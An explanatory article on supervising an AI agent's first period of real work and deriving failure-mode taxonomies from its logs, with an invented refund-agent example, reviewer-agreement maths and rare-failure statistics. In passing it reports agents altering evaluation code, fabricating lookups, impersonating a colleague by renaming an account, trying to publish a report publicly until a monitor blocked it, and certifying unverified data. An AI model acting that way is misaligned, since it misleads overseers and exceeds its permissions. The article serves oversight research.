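# Finding out how AI agents fail by supervising their first period of work

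## What a supervised first period is and what it records

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, and acting on the results. When an organisation puts an agent to work, it can begin with a supervised period of real work, during which it limits the agent's access, records what the agent does and keeps someone ready to step in. This makes early mistakes less harmful and leaves a record that people can use to work out how that agent tends to fail on those tasks.

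Companies already work this way to some degree. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Interviewees reported releasing agents inside their own organisations first, where errors do less harm and oversight is easier. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The answers date from 2025, so the ten-step figure is probably too low by now, but the reasons for releasing agents internally first still hold.

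A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. A log is the stored record of a run (papers also call it a trace, trajectory or transcript). A failure is a run, or a step in it, that misses the goal or breaks a rule the agent had received. The supervisor watches the agent work and can approve, correct or stop it. The reviewer, a person or a model, reads the logs afterwards and labels the failures. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, defined precisely enough that two reviewers would assign the same failures to it. The anticipated list contains the failure modes that the organisation wrote down before the agent started, plus the tests it based on them.

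In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, and then pays the refund, declines it or passes the case to an employee. The shop supervises the agent for 400 runs and marks 60 of them, or 15%, as failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists documented failures in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

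Nobody marked the other 340 runs, but some of them may still have failed. An outcome check tests only the final result, so it will pass a run that ends in the right refund even if the agent never verified who was asking for it. A failure that raises no error and passes the outcome check is a silent failure, and the 340 runs may include any number of these.

### Failure, cause and symptom

Suppose that in one of the 60 runs the agent refunds €80 on a €40 order. The wrong payment is the failure. The symptom is whatever made somebody notice it, such as a mismatch in the accounts a week later. The cause may be that the order database returned the item twice, or that the model read the wrong line of the policy.

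Software engineers have long drawn these distinctions, but they use different terms for them. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) describes a model by the computer scientists Laprie and Avižienis, in which a fault is the presumed cause, an error is a detectable bad state inside the system, and a failure is a deviation from specified behaviour that someone outside can see. The glossary of the engineering body IEEE uses "error" for what that model calls a fault. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can also be a human action. A reviewer can use any of these vocabularies as long as the log entry distinguishes the cause, the bad internal state and the visible failure.

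*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway through which coding agents build and run scientific computations on shared clusters. When a program there exits before writing its output files, the scheduler puts the job on hold and reports which files are missing but not why. A reviewer who labelled failures from that message would group unrelated crashes under "missing files". The team therefore directs the agent to the job's own error log.

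*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular situation, such as an ambiguous request or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are lapses in observing, understanding, deciding or executing, and the term describes observable behaviour without claiming that the agent thinks like a person. In one example, similar to the refund case, a support agent usually gives good personalised advice, but sometimes a rate limit blocks its access to the order history. It then falls back on generic answers, and the model looks careless to someone who sees only those answers.

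One failure can also have several causes. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the page is a contextual factor and the missing input filter is a system factor. A count of 60 failures is therefore a poor substitute for a count of their causes.

### Three arrangements for supervision

Who acts determines how much of this a log can capture. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each action. They distinguish five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Thareja and colleagues use a coarser scale of assist, approve and autopilot, which is close to the division that matters for finding failures.

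**The agent proposes and a person acts.** One version is shadow mode, in which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the new system logs what it would have done while the existing one stays in control. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which lays out a 90-day plan for smaller companies, treats shadow mode as the most important discipline in the plan and expects it to expose missing data, fragile integrations and correction work that employees had been doing unnoticed. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a version in production. The system offers reference answers on waybills while human auditors go on deciding every case, so each decision doubles as a label at no extra cost. (The deployed version ran on compiled rules, with its language model dormant.)

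This arrangement exposes wrong decisions of every kind, including ones too harmful to let through, and prevents their consequences. But because the person acts, the agent's next step starts from a situation the person created, so nobody sees what the agent would do after its own mistake. That is a serious gap for long tasks, where small errors compound, and it is why some training methods collect corrections in situations the learner itself reaches. In the refund example, the shop would see the agent propose €80 but would not find out whether, having paid it, the agent would notice the mistake, ask for the money back, or pay again.

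**A person approves each step before the agent takes it.** In practice, approval tends to be required only for steps that change something important. Under the default setting that Thareja and colleagues chose, the agent reads freely and edits files in the user's own project without asking, but it needs approval to write anywhere else or submit a computation. Developers often start with step-by-step approval and loosen it later. According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), developers at Zup began by confirming every edit and command, then switched to the autonomous mode as they grew more confident.

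During a supervised first period, the log records many near misses. It shows the agent's bad proposals, often next to the supervisor's corrections, but those proposals never take effect, so the failure rate of finished runs makes the agent look better than it is. However, a rejected proposal is not always a clear error. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent that they introduced in three stages. First, software recorded how human operators worked. Then the agent proposed actions, which operators accepted or corrected. Finally, the agent carried out important actions alone only if a second model, trained on the operators' verdicts, scored them highly enough. The team took 9,370 rejected proposals from four days of the middle stage, grouped them by type of action, and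 had annotators read 100 from each group. They estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from operator preference or optional steps.

An approval is also weak evidence that anyone checked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, each was shown one plainly dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such prompts with an automated check, and the participants worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the exact share may not carry over to a shop's refund desk. But there is similar evidence from an independent source. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds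 weaknesses in user review in 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. When a supervisor approves an action without reading it, any failure goes through and the log wrongly shows that the action was checked.

**The agent acts freely within limited access while a person or an automated system monitors it.** OpenAI's limited internal use of a long-running model is one example. With practice, users also seem to move towards this arrangement, stepping in during the work instead of before it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new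 users.

Only this arrangement shows whether an agent that has made a mistake recovers, gets stuck in a loop, or builds ten further steps on a wrong figure. It also reveals failures that nobody inside the organisation would recognise until a customer complained. Access limits prevent whole classes of failure, but they also remove the evidence about them. If the refund agent has no tool for deleting customer accounts, 400 clean runs are no evidence of what it would do with such a tool.

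A monitor that blocks single actions can prevent an action's effect while keeping the attempt visible. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked it. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route, so the finished work may not show what it tried earlier, and the log has to record the block.

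### What the log must hold

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for using activity logs to trace harm to its source after an incident. Ezell and colleagues go further and match each kind of record to the kind of cause it can reveal. The table below adapts their list to a supervised period. The interventions row draws on *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), and the outcome row draws on Kirgis and colleagues.

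| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Instructions: the developer's standing prompt, the user's request, any policy text | To decide whether the agent broke a rule or never received it |
| Tool calls and results, error codes, the tool's state before and after | To tell a bad decision from a sound decision on bad data |
| Visible reasoning | To form hypotheses about what the agent overlooked or misread |
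| Versions and settings of model, prompt, scaffolding and tools, with a change log | To rerun the case and to see whether an update introduced the failure |
| Interventions: approvals, edits, rejections and stops, how long each took, what the screen displayed | To separate the agent's conduct from the supervisor's |
| Final result, the check on it and the verdict | To find cases where the check itself was wrong |
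| Timestamps and identifiers | To put the events in order and join records from different systems |

Some of these records are harder to get than they look. Instructions reach the model from several places, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be difficult. Visible reasoning can plainly state a bad plan, but Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is more useful for suggesting why an agent failed than for confirming it. Records of interventions lose most of their value if they show only whether the person approved the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product that lets the person change a proposed action's parameters or add context before it goes ahead. If the person corrects an amount from €80 to €40, the reviewer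 learns far more from a record of that correction than from a record that €80 was refused.

Privacy, however, is a reason to record less. The gateway described by Thareja and colleagues always keeps a "failure episode" for each failed computation, which records whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether a rerun followed, how it ended, and whether the suggestion fixed the problem. It keeps prompts, responses and the contents of tool calls only for users who opt in. The episodes can show where the agent's help falls short, but explaining why requires the conversations. Retention periods also limit which records are available. Ezell and colleagues cite a default of 30 days at Anthropic in 2025, with longer storage for detected misuse. On similar terms, a shop would no longer have the log when a customer disputed a refund after two months.

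### Looking first, and what cannot wait

Skipping much of this by measuring only errors defined in advance tends to work badly for agents, as Andrew Ng explains in the letter *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*. A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 can be wrong in only two ways, but an agent that enters invoices into a database can take the wrong due date or amount, confuse the payer with the biller, mistake the currency, or make a faulty call that breaks the verification step. Ng recommends building a quick prototype and reading a handful of outputs by hand before writing the measures. Reviewers can begin with open coding, which means writing free-text notes without fixed categories.

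An agent that has eight tools and takes ten steps has 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, possible sequences of tool calls, even before counting the different inputs to each call. Nobody can list all of those and mark the bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already exploited scoring bugs and altered evaluation code in ways that the designers had not foreseen. In the gateway of Thareja and colleagues, the team adds to a catalogue of failure modes, each with an error signature, a cause and a fix, as it traces new failures to recurring causes.

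This approach assumes that the organisation can tolerate the first occurrence of a failure. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report with authors from companies, universities and civil-society groups, starts from the cases where it cannot. It argues that the need for automated monitoring during the run rises with the stakes of an action, the difficulty of undoing it, and how much the agent's tools and memory enable it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions are starting a financial transaction, deleting or overwriting data, and sending a message. The refund agent routinely does two of these. The report also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and can overwhelm people with alerts if badly calibrated.

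The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one calls for a list of the ways an agent might fail and the other for a list of the actions it can take. The refund agent might overpay in more ways than anyone could list, but it has only one tool that moves money and one that sends messages. Before the first run, the shop can cap payments and require an identity check without knowing why the agent might get an amount wrong. It will still miss some precautions. Thareja and colleagues learned only while trying out their gateway that writes outside the project folders must always require approval, since a write to the agent's own configuration could change its permissions. And unless the shop also logs every payment the agent attempts above the cap, it won't see the failures the cap prevents.

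## How people turn logs into a list of failure modes

The online shop now has 60 failed runs and no names for what went wrong in them. People who turn logs like these into a list of failure modes usually borrow a method from sociology, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). The researcher starts without a hypothesis, reads closely, and builds categories from the cases themselves. Each new case is compared with earlier ones, and the researcher changes the categories when a case doesn't fit.

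The fullest published example for agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from systems in which several agents with different roles work on one task. Accounts of its size differ because *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, describes an early version covering 150 tasks, while the current version is advertised as having more than 1,600 logs. Six experts read 150 logs to make the list of failure modes, and a language model then used the list to label 1,642 logs, so the published frequencies come mostly from the model's labels.

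### From notes to named modes

The first step is to choose which logs to read. Cemri and colleagues used theoretical sampling, which means picking cases for their variety. They chose five systems that organise their agents differently, and tasks in programming and mathematics. This helps to find many kinds of failure but gives little evidence of how often each occurs in ordinary use. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) instead drew 50 tasks at random from each of five benchmarks, including one on returning and exchanging retail orders. They analysed 30 of each 50 and kept the other 20 for testing fixes. The shop has few enough failures to read them all, and it should also read some of the 340 runs that nobody marked.

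Next comes open coding. Three of the shop's free-text notes might look like this:

- Run 31: customer sent back one mug of two, agent refunded both.
- Run 87: €80 paid on a €40 order. The order lookup lists the item twice.
- Run 203: right item, but agent refunded the list price. Customer had used a discount code.

These three notes have enough detail for the reviewer to see that each customer got back more than they had paid for the returned items, and to group them as "overpayment". A note that just said "hallucination" would be useless a week later, when the reviewer needs to compare it with others.

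A fourth note, on run 140, reads "refunded twice, payment tool timed out the first time". That customer also got too much money, so the reviewer puts it on the same pile, then takes it out again. The agent had the amount right, but repeated a payment because it couldn't tell whether the first one had gone through. The definition now needs a boundary: *Overpayment: in a single payment, the agent refunds more than the customer paid for the returned items. Label a second payment for the same return as a duplicate payment.*

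Much of the work is drawing boundaries like this, because different failures can look alike. In one log that Cemri and colleagues discuss, an agent operating a phone app has the required username format but doesn't pass it on. The supervising agent doesn't request it, and the login fails repeatedly. The reviewers labelled this "information withholding". But information can also go missing because an agent ignored a message or because the system cut off the earlier conversation, and MAST has a separate mode for each.

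Suppose the shop's reviewers sort all 60 failures and count each one once, by the first error that led to it. They end up with ten failure modes.

| Failure mode | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Overpayment | 22 |
| Wrong deadline: misjudges whether the item came back in time | 14 |
| Guessed order: picks one of several possible orders without asking | 9 |
| Skipped identity check | 6 |
| False confirmation: announces a refund although the payment failed | 3 |
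| Duplicate payment | 2 |
| Decides a case that the policy reserves for an employee | 1 |
| Follows an instruction in the customer's message against the policy | 1 |
| Sends one customer's order details to another | 1 |
| Wrong currency | 1 |

The two largest modes account for 60% of the failures and the four largest for 85%. The shop would be unwise to drop the last four, even though each has occurred only once and so is not yet a recurring way of failing. One of them, sending a customer's details to a stranger, could do more harm than all 14 wrong deadlines.

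MAST has 14 modes in three categories. Five concern system design, such as disobeying the task specification, repeating finished steps, or not recognising when to stop. Six concern misalignment between agents, though some of these, such as failing to ask for clarification, could also occur in an agent working alone. Three concern checking: ending too early, checking too little, and checking wrongly. Step repetition is the most common mode at 15.7%, followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action at 13.2%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so each is a mode's share of all labels rather than the share of runs in which it appears.

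### Checking that reviewers agree

A colleague may read a definition differently from the person who wrote it, so several people label the same logs independently and compare results. Cemri and colleagues had three annotators do this in three rounds of five logs each. After each round, the annotators discussed their disagreements, then reworded definitions and added, merged or deleted modes. The discussions alone took about ten hours. Over the three rounds, the draft list went from 18 modes to 14.

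The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If they agree on a share *p* of cases, and would agree on a share *c* by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of the shop's 60 failures is an overpayment. Each says yes to 22, and 20 of these are the same failures. They disagree on four failures and agree on the other 56, or 93%. By chance they would agree on (22/60)² + (38/60)², or 54%, so kappa is 0.86. Now suppose each reviewer labels three failures as false confirmation, with only one in common. They again disagree on four failures and agree on 93%, but because both say no almost every time, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is only 0.30.

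Average agreement across all modes can therefore be high even when reviewers barely agree on the rare ones. If each reviewer uses a mode only once, kappa is 1 if they applied it to the same failure and just below 0 if they didn't, so it is a poor measure of agreement on that mode.

MAST's kappa of 0.88 is high, but it is an average from the final rounds, after the annotators had spent hours settling their differences over a small number of logs. The later kappa of 0.79 is probably more informative, because human annotators reached it by applying the finished list to logs from two systems and two benchmarks that weren't used to develop it. That is still strong agreement, and it suggests that the definitions work beyond the logs they were based on.

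In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through 148 logs of agents that were researching questions on the web or fixing bugs in code. They started with a list of about 20 error types, grouped into reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination, which the paper supports with earlier research. For each error, they recorded its location, the evidence, a description and its impact. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per log.

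Further reviewers then checked 63 of the logs and changed the labels on 5.63% of the steps in the bug-fixing logs and 5.31% in the web-research logs. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement. It is a weaker test than independent labelling, because a checker who sees an existing label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one themselves. Also, only 575 of the 1,987 steps in the full collection contain an error, and the rest give a checker little to change. If most of the changes fell on steps with errors, the checkers changed the labels on roughly one in six of those steps.

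The changes also show which definitions were weak. In the bug-fixing logs, a third of the changes concerned "resource abuse", meaning too many calls to the same tool, and reviewers can easily differ over how many calls are too many. Two categories can also be hard to tell apart. In another entry, an agent prints a tool's entire output despite instructions to print at most 500 characters. The annotator files this under failures to handle context, but a colleague could reasonably have called it a failure to follow instructions.

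The experts behind MAST each spent more than 20 hours on their 150 logs, or over 120 hours in total. Deshpande and colleagues report that annotating a log took 30 to 40 minutes, or almost two hours with all the checking. At almost two hours per log, the shop's 60 failures would take one person about three weeks, although a refund log is probably much shorter than the ones in that study.

### Which error to count

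The total depends on which errors reviewers count. The shop counts only the first error that matters in each run, a rule close to the one in *Aegis*, so it reports 60 failures from 60 runs. If its reviewers instead reported errors as often as Deshpande and colleagues did, they would list about 340 from the same runs.

Song and colleagues break each task into subtasks. If a customer asks an airline's agent to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest alternative, the agent has to retrieve the customer's profile, find the reservation, find the cheapest flight, and change the booking. They split changing the booking into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and carrying it out, because an agent can fail at either and the fixes differ. They define a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask, and leave out errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped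 command.

They applied this rule to 142 logs of failed runs, containing 3,656 turns between agent and environment, and arrived at six modes. In two, the agent fails to find information, because it doesn't reach the data it needs or is mistaken about where it is in the system. In three, the agent fails to use information it has, because it processes a tool's output wrongly, breaks a rule of the domain, or doesn't follow the user's instructions. In the sixth, the agent runs out of turns or text allowance.

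The rule keeps reviewers from counting one mistake several times. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, the amount, the deadline and the message to the customer may all be wrong as well. A reviewer who labelled every error would then record four problems where the shop needs to fix one. The rule also makes the counts add up to the number of failed runs, so they are easier to compare from month to month.

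Recording only the first error in each failed run also has drawbacks. A second error may have nothing to do with the first, so a shop that fixes only the first may find that the runs still fail. This method also misses errors that the agent recovers from. If the agent pays €80 instead of €40, notices, and gets the money back, the run ends well and nobody counts the error, though the shop would want to know about it. Reviewers also need some idea of what the agent should have done in order to say where it first went wrong. A benchmark supplies the expected sequence of tool calls, but a refund desk usually doesn't have one.

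In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In 34 of the runs, they also recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

A language model, Claude, annotated the runs by following a written protocol. The team reports no measure of its agreement with human annotators, so the results are weaker evidence than those of the hand-labelled studies. A partial check is possible for 88 of the runs, where people had already marked the decisive step, meaning the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the failure within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs. Its choice was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption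 that the marked step acted on. It was later in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that people marked and a different error caused the failure. Even people who agree to label the first error can disagree about where it is.

### When the label describes the symptom

In the runs that Wang and colleagues compared with the human labels, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A reviewer who starts from the bad result and reads back a few steps will often stop before reaching the fault.

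In one log they describe, from a simulated software company, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored. The agent is logged in as an administrator and renames its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sends the question to somebody else, addressed to Alex, and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. A reviewer could accurately label this as repetition or a failure to stop, but neither label mentions the renaming. A limit on waiting would end such a run sooner, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from renaming accounts.

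The same problem shows up in the counts. Wang and colleagues also gave the 95 runs MAST labels, and 44 were labeled "incorrect verification". In 16 of those, the trouble began with a wrong decision, and in another 16 with a fabrication, such as a lookup that the agent claimed to have made. In six, an agent had passed on a corrupted version of the task, in four, an agent had misread or dropped an observation, and in two, the original instructions were defective. A check approved bad work in all 44 runs, but no single fix would cover them. Requiring a source for each fact might catch fabrications, but it wouldn't help a team that is solving the wrong task.

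Some causes of failure lie outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended its work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found this by searching the raw text of the logs, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. Human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 runs, most often the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but the annotators' labels don't show that the final answer came from the software.

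The shop's largest mode, "overpayment," has this weakness too. It describes what went wrong but not why. Suppose the reviewers recheck the 22 cases and find that the agent used the order total for a partial return in 11, the database listed an item twice in seven, and the agent overlooked a discount in four. Preventing the seven database cases requires fixing the database, because no change to the agent's instructions would reliably prevent them. The shop can keep one mode and record the cause in a second column, or split it by cause and have twelve modes instead of ten. Either is defensible, so the number of modes depends partly on how finely the reviewers divide them.

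A third column could record the evidence in the log that should have stopped the agent. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

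These percentages don't show how often agents ignore warnings in general, because the study includes only failed runs and so leaves out every case in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. The study still gives reviewers a reason to look for the evidence, since a failure the agent could have caught needs a different fix from one it couldn't have known about. In run 203, for example, the agent had already opened the order record that contained the discount.

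### Whether the categories reflect the reviewers

One objection to this process is that reviewers find the categories they are looking for. The published lists partly support this, since each reflects the question its makers asked.

| Study | What the team wanted to know | What it counted | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Where better system design could help | Each mode present in a run | 14 modes in 3 categories |
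| Deshpande and colleagues | Which errors occur, and at which step | Every error | About 20 types in 3 groups |
| Song and colleagues | What to change in the agent's environment | First unsuccessful subtask | 6 modes |
| Wang and colleagues | Where errors enter and what could stop them | Earliest fault that led to the failure | 7 kinds of origin, plus phase and place |

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues studied which abilities agents lack. They sorted the failures in about 10,000 logs into failures of action and planning, of monitoring, and of evaluating outcomes, and linked each type to skills such as keeping track of the situation or following a policy.

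The refund for two mugs instead of one would probably count as disobeying the task specification in MAST, as misinterpreting a tool's output for Deshpande and colleagues, and as a lapse in tracking the situation for Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. None of these labels is wrong, but the remedy would be clearer instructions for the first, a clearer order record for the second, and further training of the model for the third. The shop can't retrain the model, so a list organised by the model's abilities would be of little use to it.

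Agreement scores measure only whether people who have learned the definitions apply them in the same way. Two reviewers could label the same 44 runs "incorrect verification" without either knowing what went wrong. A high score also doesn't show that the list is complete, since reviewers can be consistent about forcing an unfamiliar failure into the nearest category. A "none of these" label helps reveal missing categories, provided someone checks how often reviewers use it. It also helps to have someone who didn't write the definitions try them out, such as an employee from the refund desk.

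A better test of a category is whether acting on it reduces failures. Song and colleagues used their failure modes to redesign the environment, for example by moving calculations and rule checks from the agent into the tools. Success rates on held-out tasks rose by 6.7 to 12.5% on average, with no change to the agents or their models. Cemri and colleagues added a check on the overall goal to one programming system and report 15.6% more success, though they used only 30 problems and many tasks still failed. Such results show that the categories identify real problems that can be reduced, but not that they worked better than another team's categories would have.

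Which failure modes belong on the list depends on the reviewers' question, which is also a reason not to simply adopt a published list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a practitioner who knows how a system is built still can't infer which of MAST's 14 failure modes it is most likely to show. In MAST's own data, one system mostly stops too early while another mostly repeats steps. A published list is probably most useful after the reviewers have written their own notes, as a check for things they missed.

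### When to stop

In grounded theory, the researcher stops at saturation, when further material yields no new categories. Cemri and colleagues report reaching this point with their 150 logs, but they don't claim that MAST covers every failure, and later work has found some it leaves out. Deshpande and colleagues include failures of outside services and faulty set-ups, and the content-filter crashes fit none of the 14 modes. Even a careful team can miss such failures, because saturation depends on which logs the reviewers chose and what kind of failure they were looking for. A team interested in how agents coordinate can reach saturation without ever recording a server error.

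Reviewers may stop finding new failure modes sooner in logs from a single system than in logs from a varied collection. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sets out to show that failures within one fixed system are often of limited kinds and tend to recur. That would help the shop, which has one agent doing one job. But the claim covers only a fixed system, and a new model, tool or returns policy can introduce failures that the earlier logs could not have contained.

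Suppose the shop's reviewers read the 60 failures in date order and find seven modes in the first 30, two more in the next 15, and the tenth in the 57th log. New modes are becoming rarer, but one appeared near the end, and four of the ten appeared in only one run each. Statisticians use such single sightings to estimate how much remains unseen. The reviewers can stop refining their definition of overpayment after 22 cases, but they have no good grounds yet for calling the list complete.

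## How many runs it takes to see a failure mode

How long the shop has to wait for a failure mode it hasn't seen yet depends on how rare that mode is. Suppose the agent pays the wrong customer in a share *p* of runs. A single run passes without this failure with probability 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent, *N* runs in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

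1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the failure happens once in 1,000 runs, the shop's 400 runs have only a 33% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, the probability of seeing no case in *N* runs, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, has to fall to 0.05, which gives *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *N* is roughly 3/*p*, or 3,000 runs here. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

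That is the number of runs needed before a case is likely to be in the logs, but a reviewer still has to notice it. If reviewers notice half the cases, they find the failure at a rate of *p*/2 per run and need twice as many runs.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of a case in 400 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of a case | Runs if reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 98% | 300 | 600 |
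| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.004% | 30 million | 60 million |

These figures are for one mode at a time. If the agent had ten modes that each occurred once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs would have only about a 60% chance of showing all ten. The shop may also want to see a failure twice before treating it as recurring, which takes about 4,700 runs at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

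The rule also works in reverse. If 400 runs contain no payment to the wrong customer, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/400, or 0.75%. At 10,000 refunds a year, that still allows up to 75 such payments. Seeing a failure once doesn't pin down its rate much better. The agent used the wrong currency once in 400 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72.

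### Test miles for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US death rate from crashes was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of the total needed.

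The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%. That requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, this would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and safer cars would take even longer.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to test for them. Common failures at the refund desk also take fewer runs to measure. The shop has seen 22 overpayments, so it can estimate their rate at 5.5%, give or take about 2.3 percentage points, but it still knows almost nothing about how often the agent sends one customer's details to another.

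### Whether the next failure will be new

The detection formula requires picking a particular failure and guessing its rate. The shop also wants to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the number of failures. The shop has seen four modes exactly once in 60 failures, so the estimate is 4/60, or about 7%.

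This works because each of the 60 failures can be compared with the other 59 to see whether its mode would have been new to a reviewer who had already read them. An overpayment would not have been new, since the other 59 include 21 overpayments. Only the four failures whose modes appeared once would have been new, so the chance that a failure shows a new mode is about 7% (4 in 60). Since 15% of runs fail, the chance per run is about 1%, or about one new mode in the next 100 runs.

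Sixty failures is a small sample for this estimate. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*, so with 60 failures the typical error could be up to 13 percentage points. The 7% is a reasonable best guess, but the shop can't rule out a figure twice as high.

Böhme brought these methods from ecology into software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treats the inputs as animals caught in a survey, and the different paths they take through the code as species. In one test of an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million.

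No input had crashed the library. Böhme counts a crash as its own species, so any crash would have been a new species, and the chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a crash. The shop could try the same argument by grouping all 400 runs, including the successful ones, by the sequence of tools the agent used. But with more than a billion possible sequences, many might occur only once, which would make the limit too high to be useful.

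Stopping when nothing new has turned up for a while is simpler but very unreliable. Böhme found that an estimate based on the time since the last new path could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds, so two weeks without a new failure at the refund desk would be a poor reason to stop looking.

Recalculating the Good–Turing figure after every run and stopping once it looks low enough has a similar weakness, because the more often the shop checks, the more likely it is to stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the shop checks it. The paper explains the limit with a gambler who bets before each run that it won't show a new failure mode. The odds are set so that the gambler loses money on average while the chance of a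 new mode is above, say, 10%, and makes money on average once it is below. If the chance stays above 10%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake does grow that much, the shop can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance of a new mode is below 10%.

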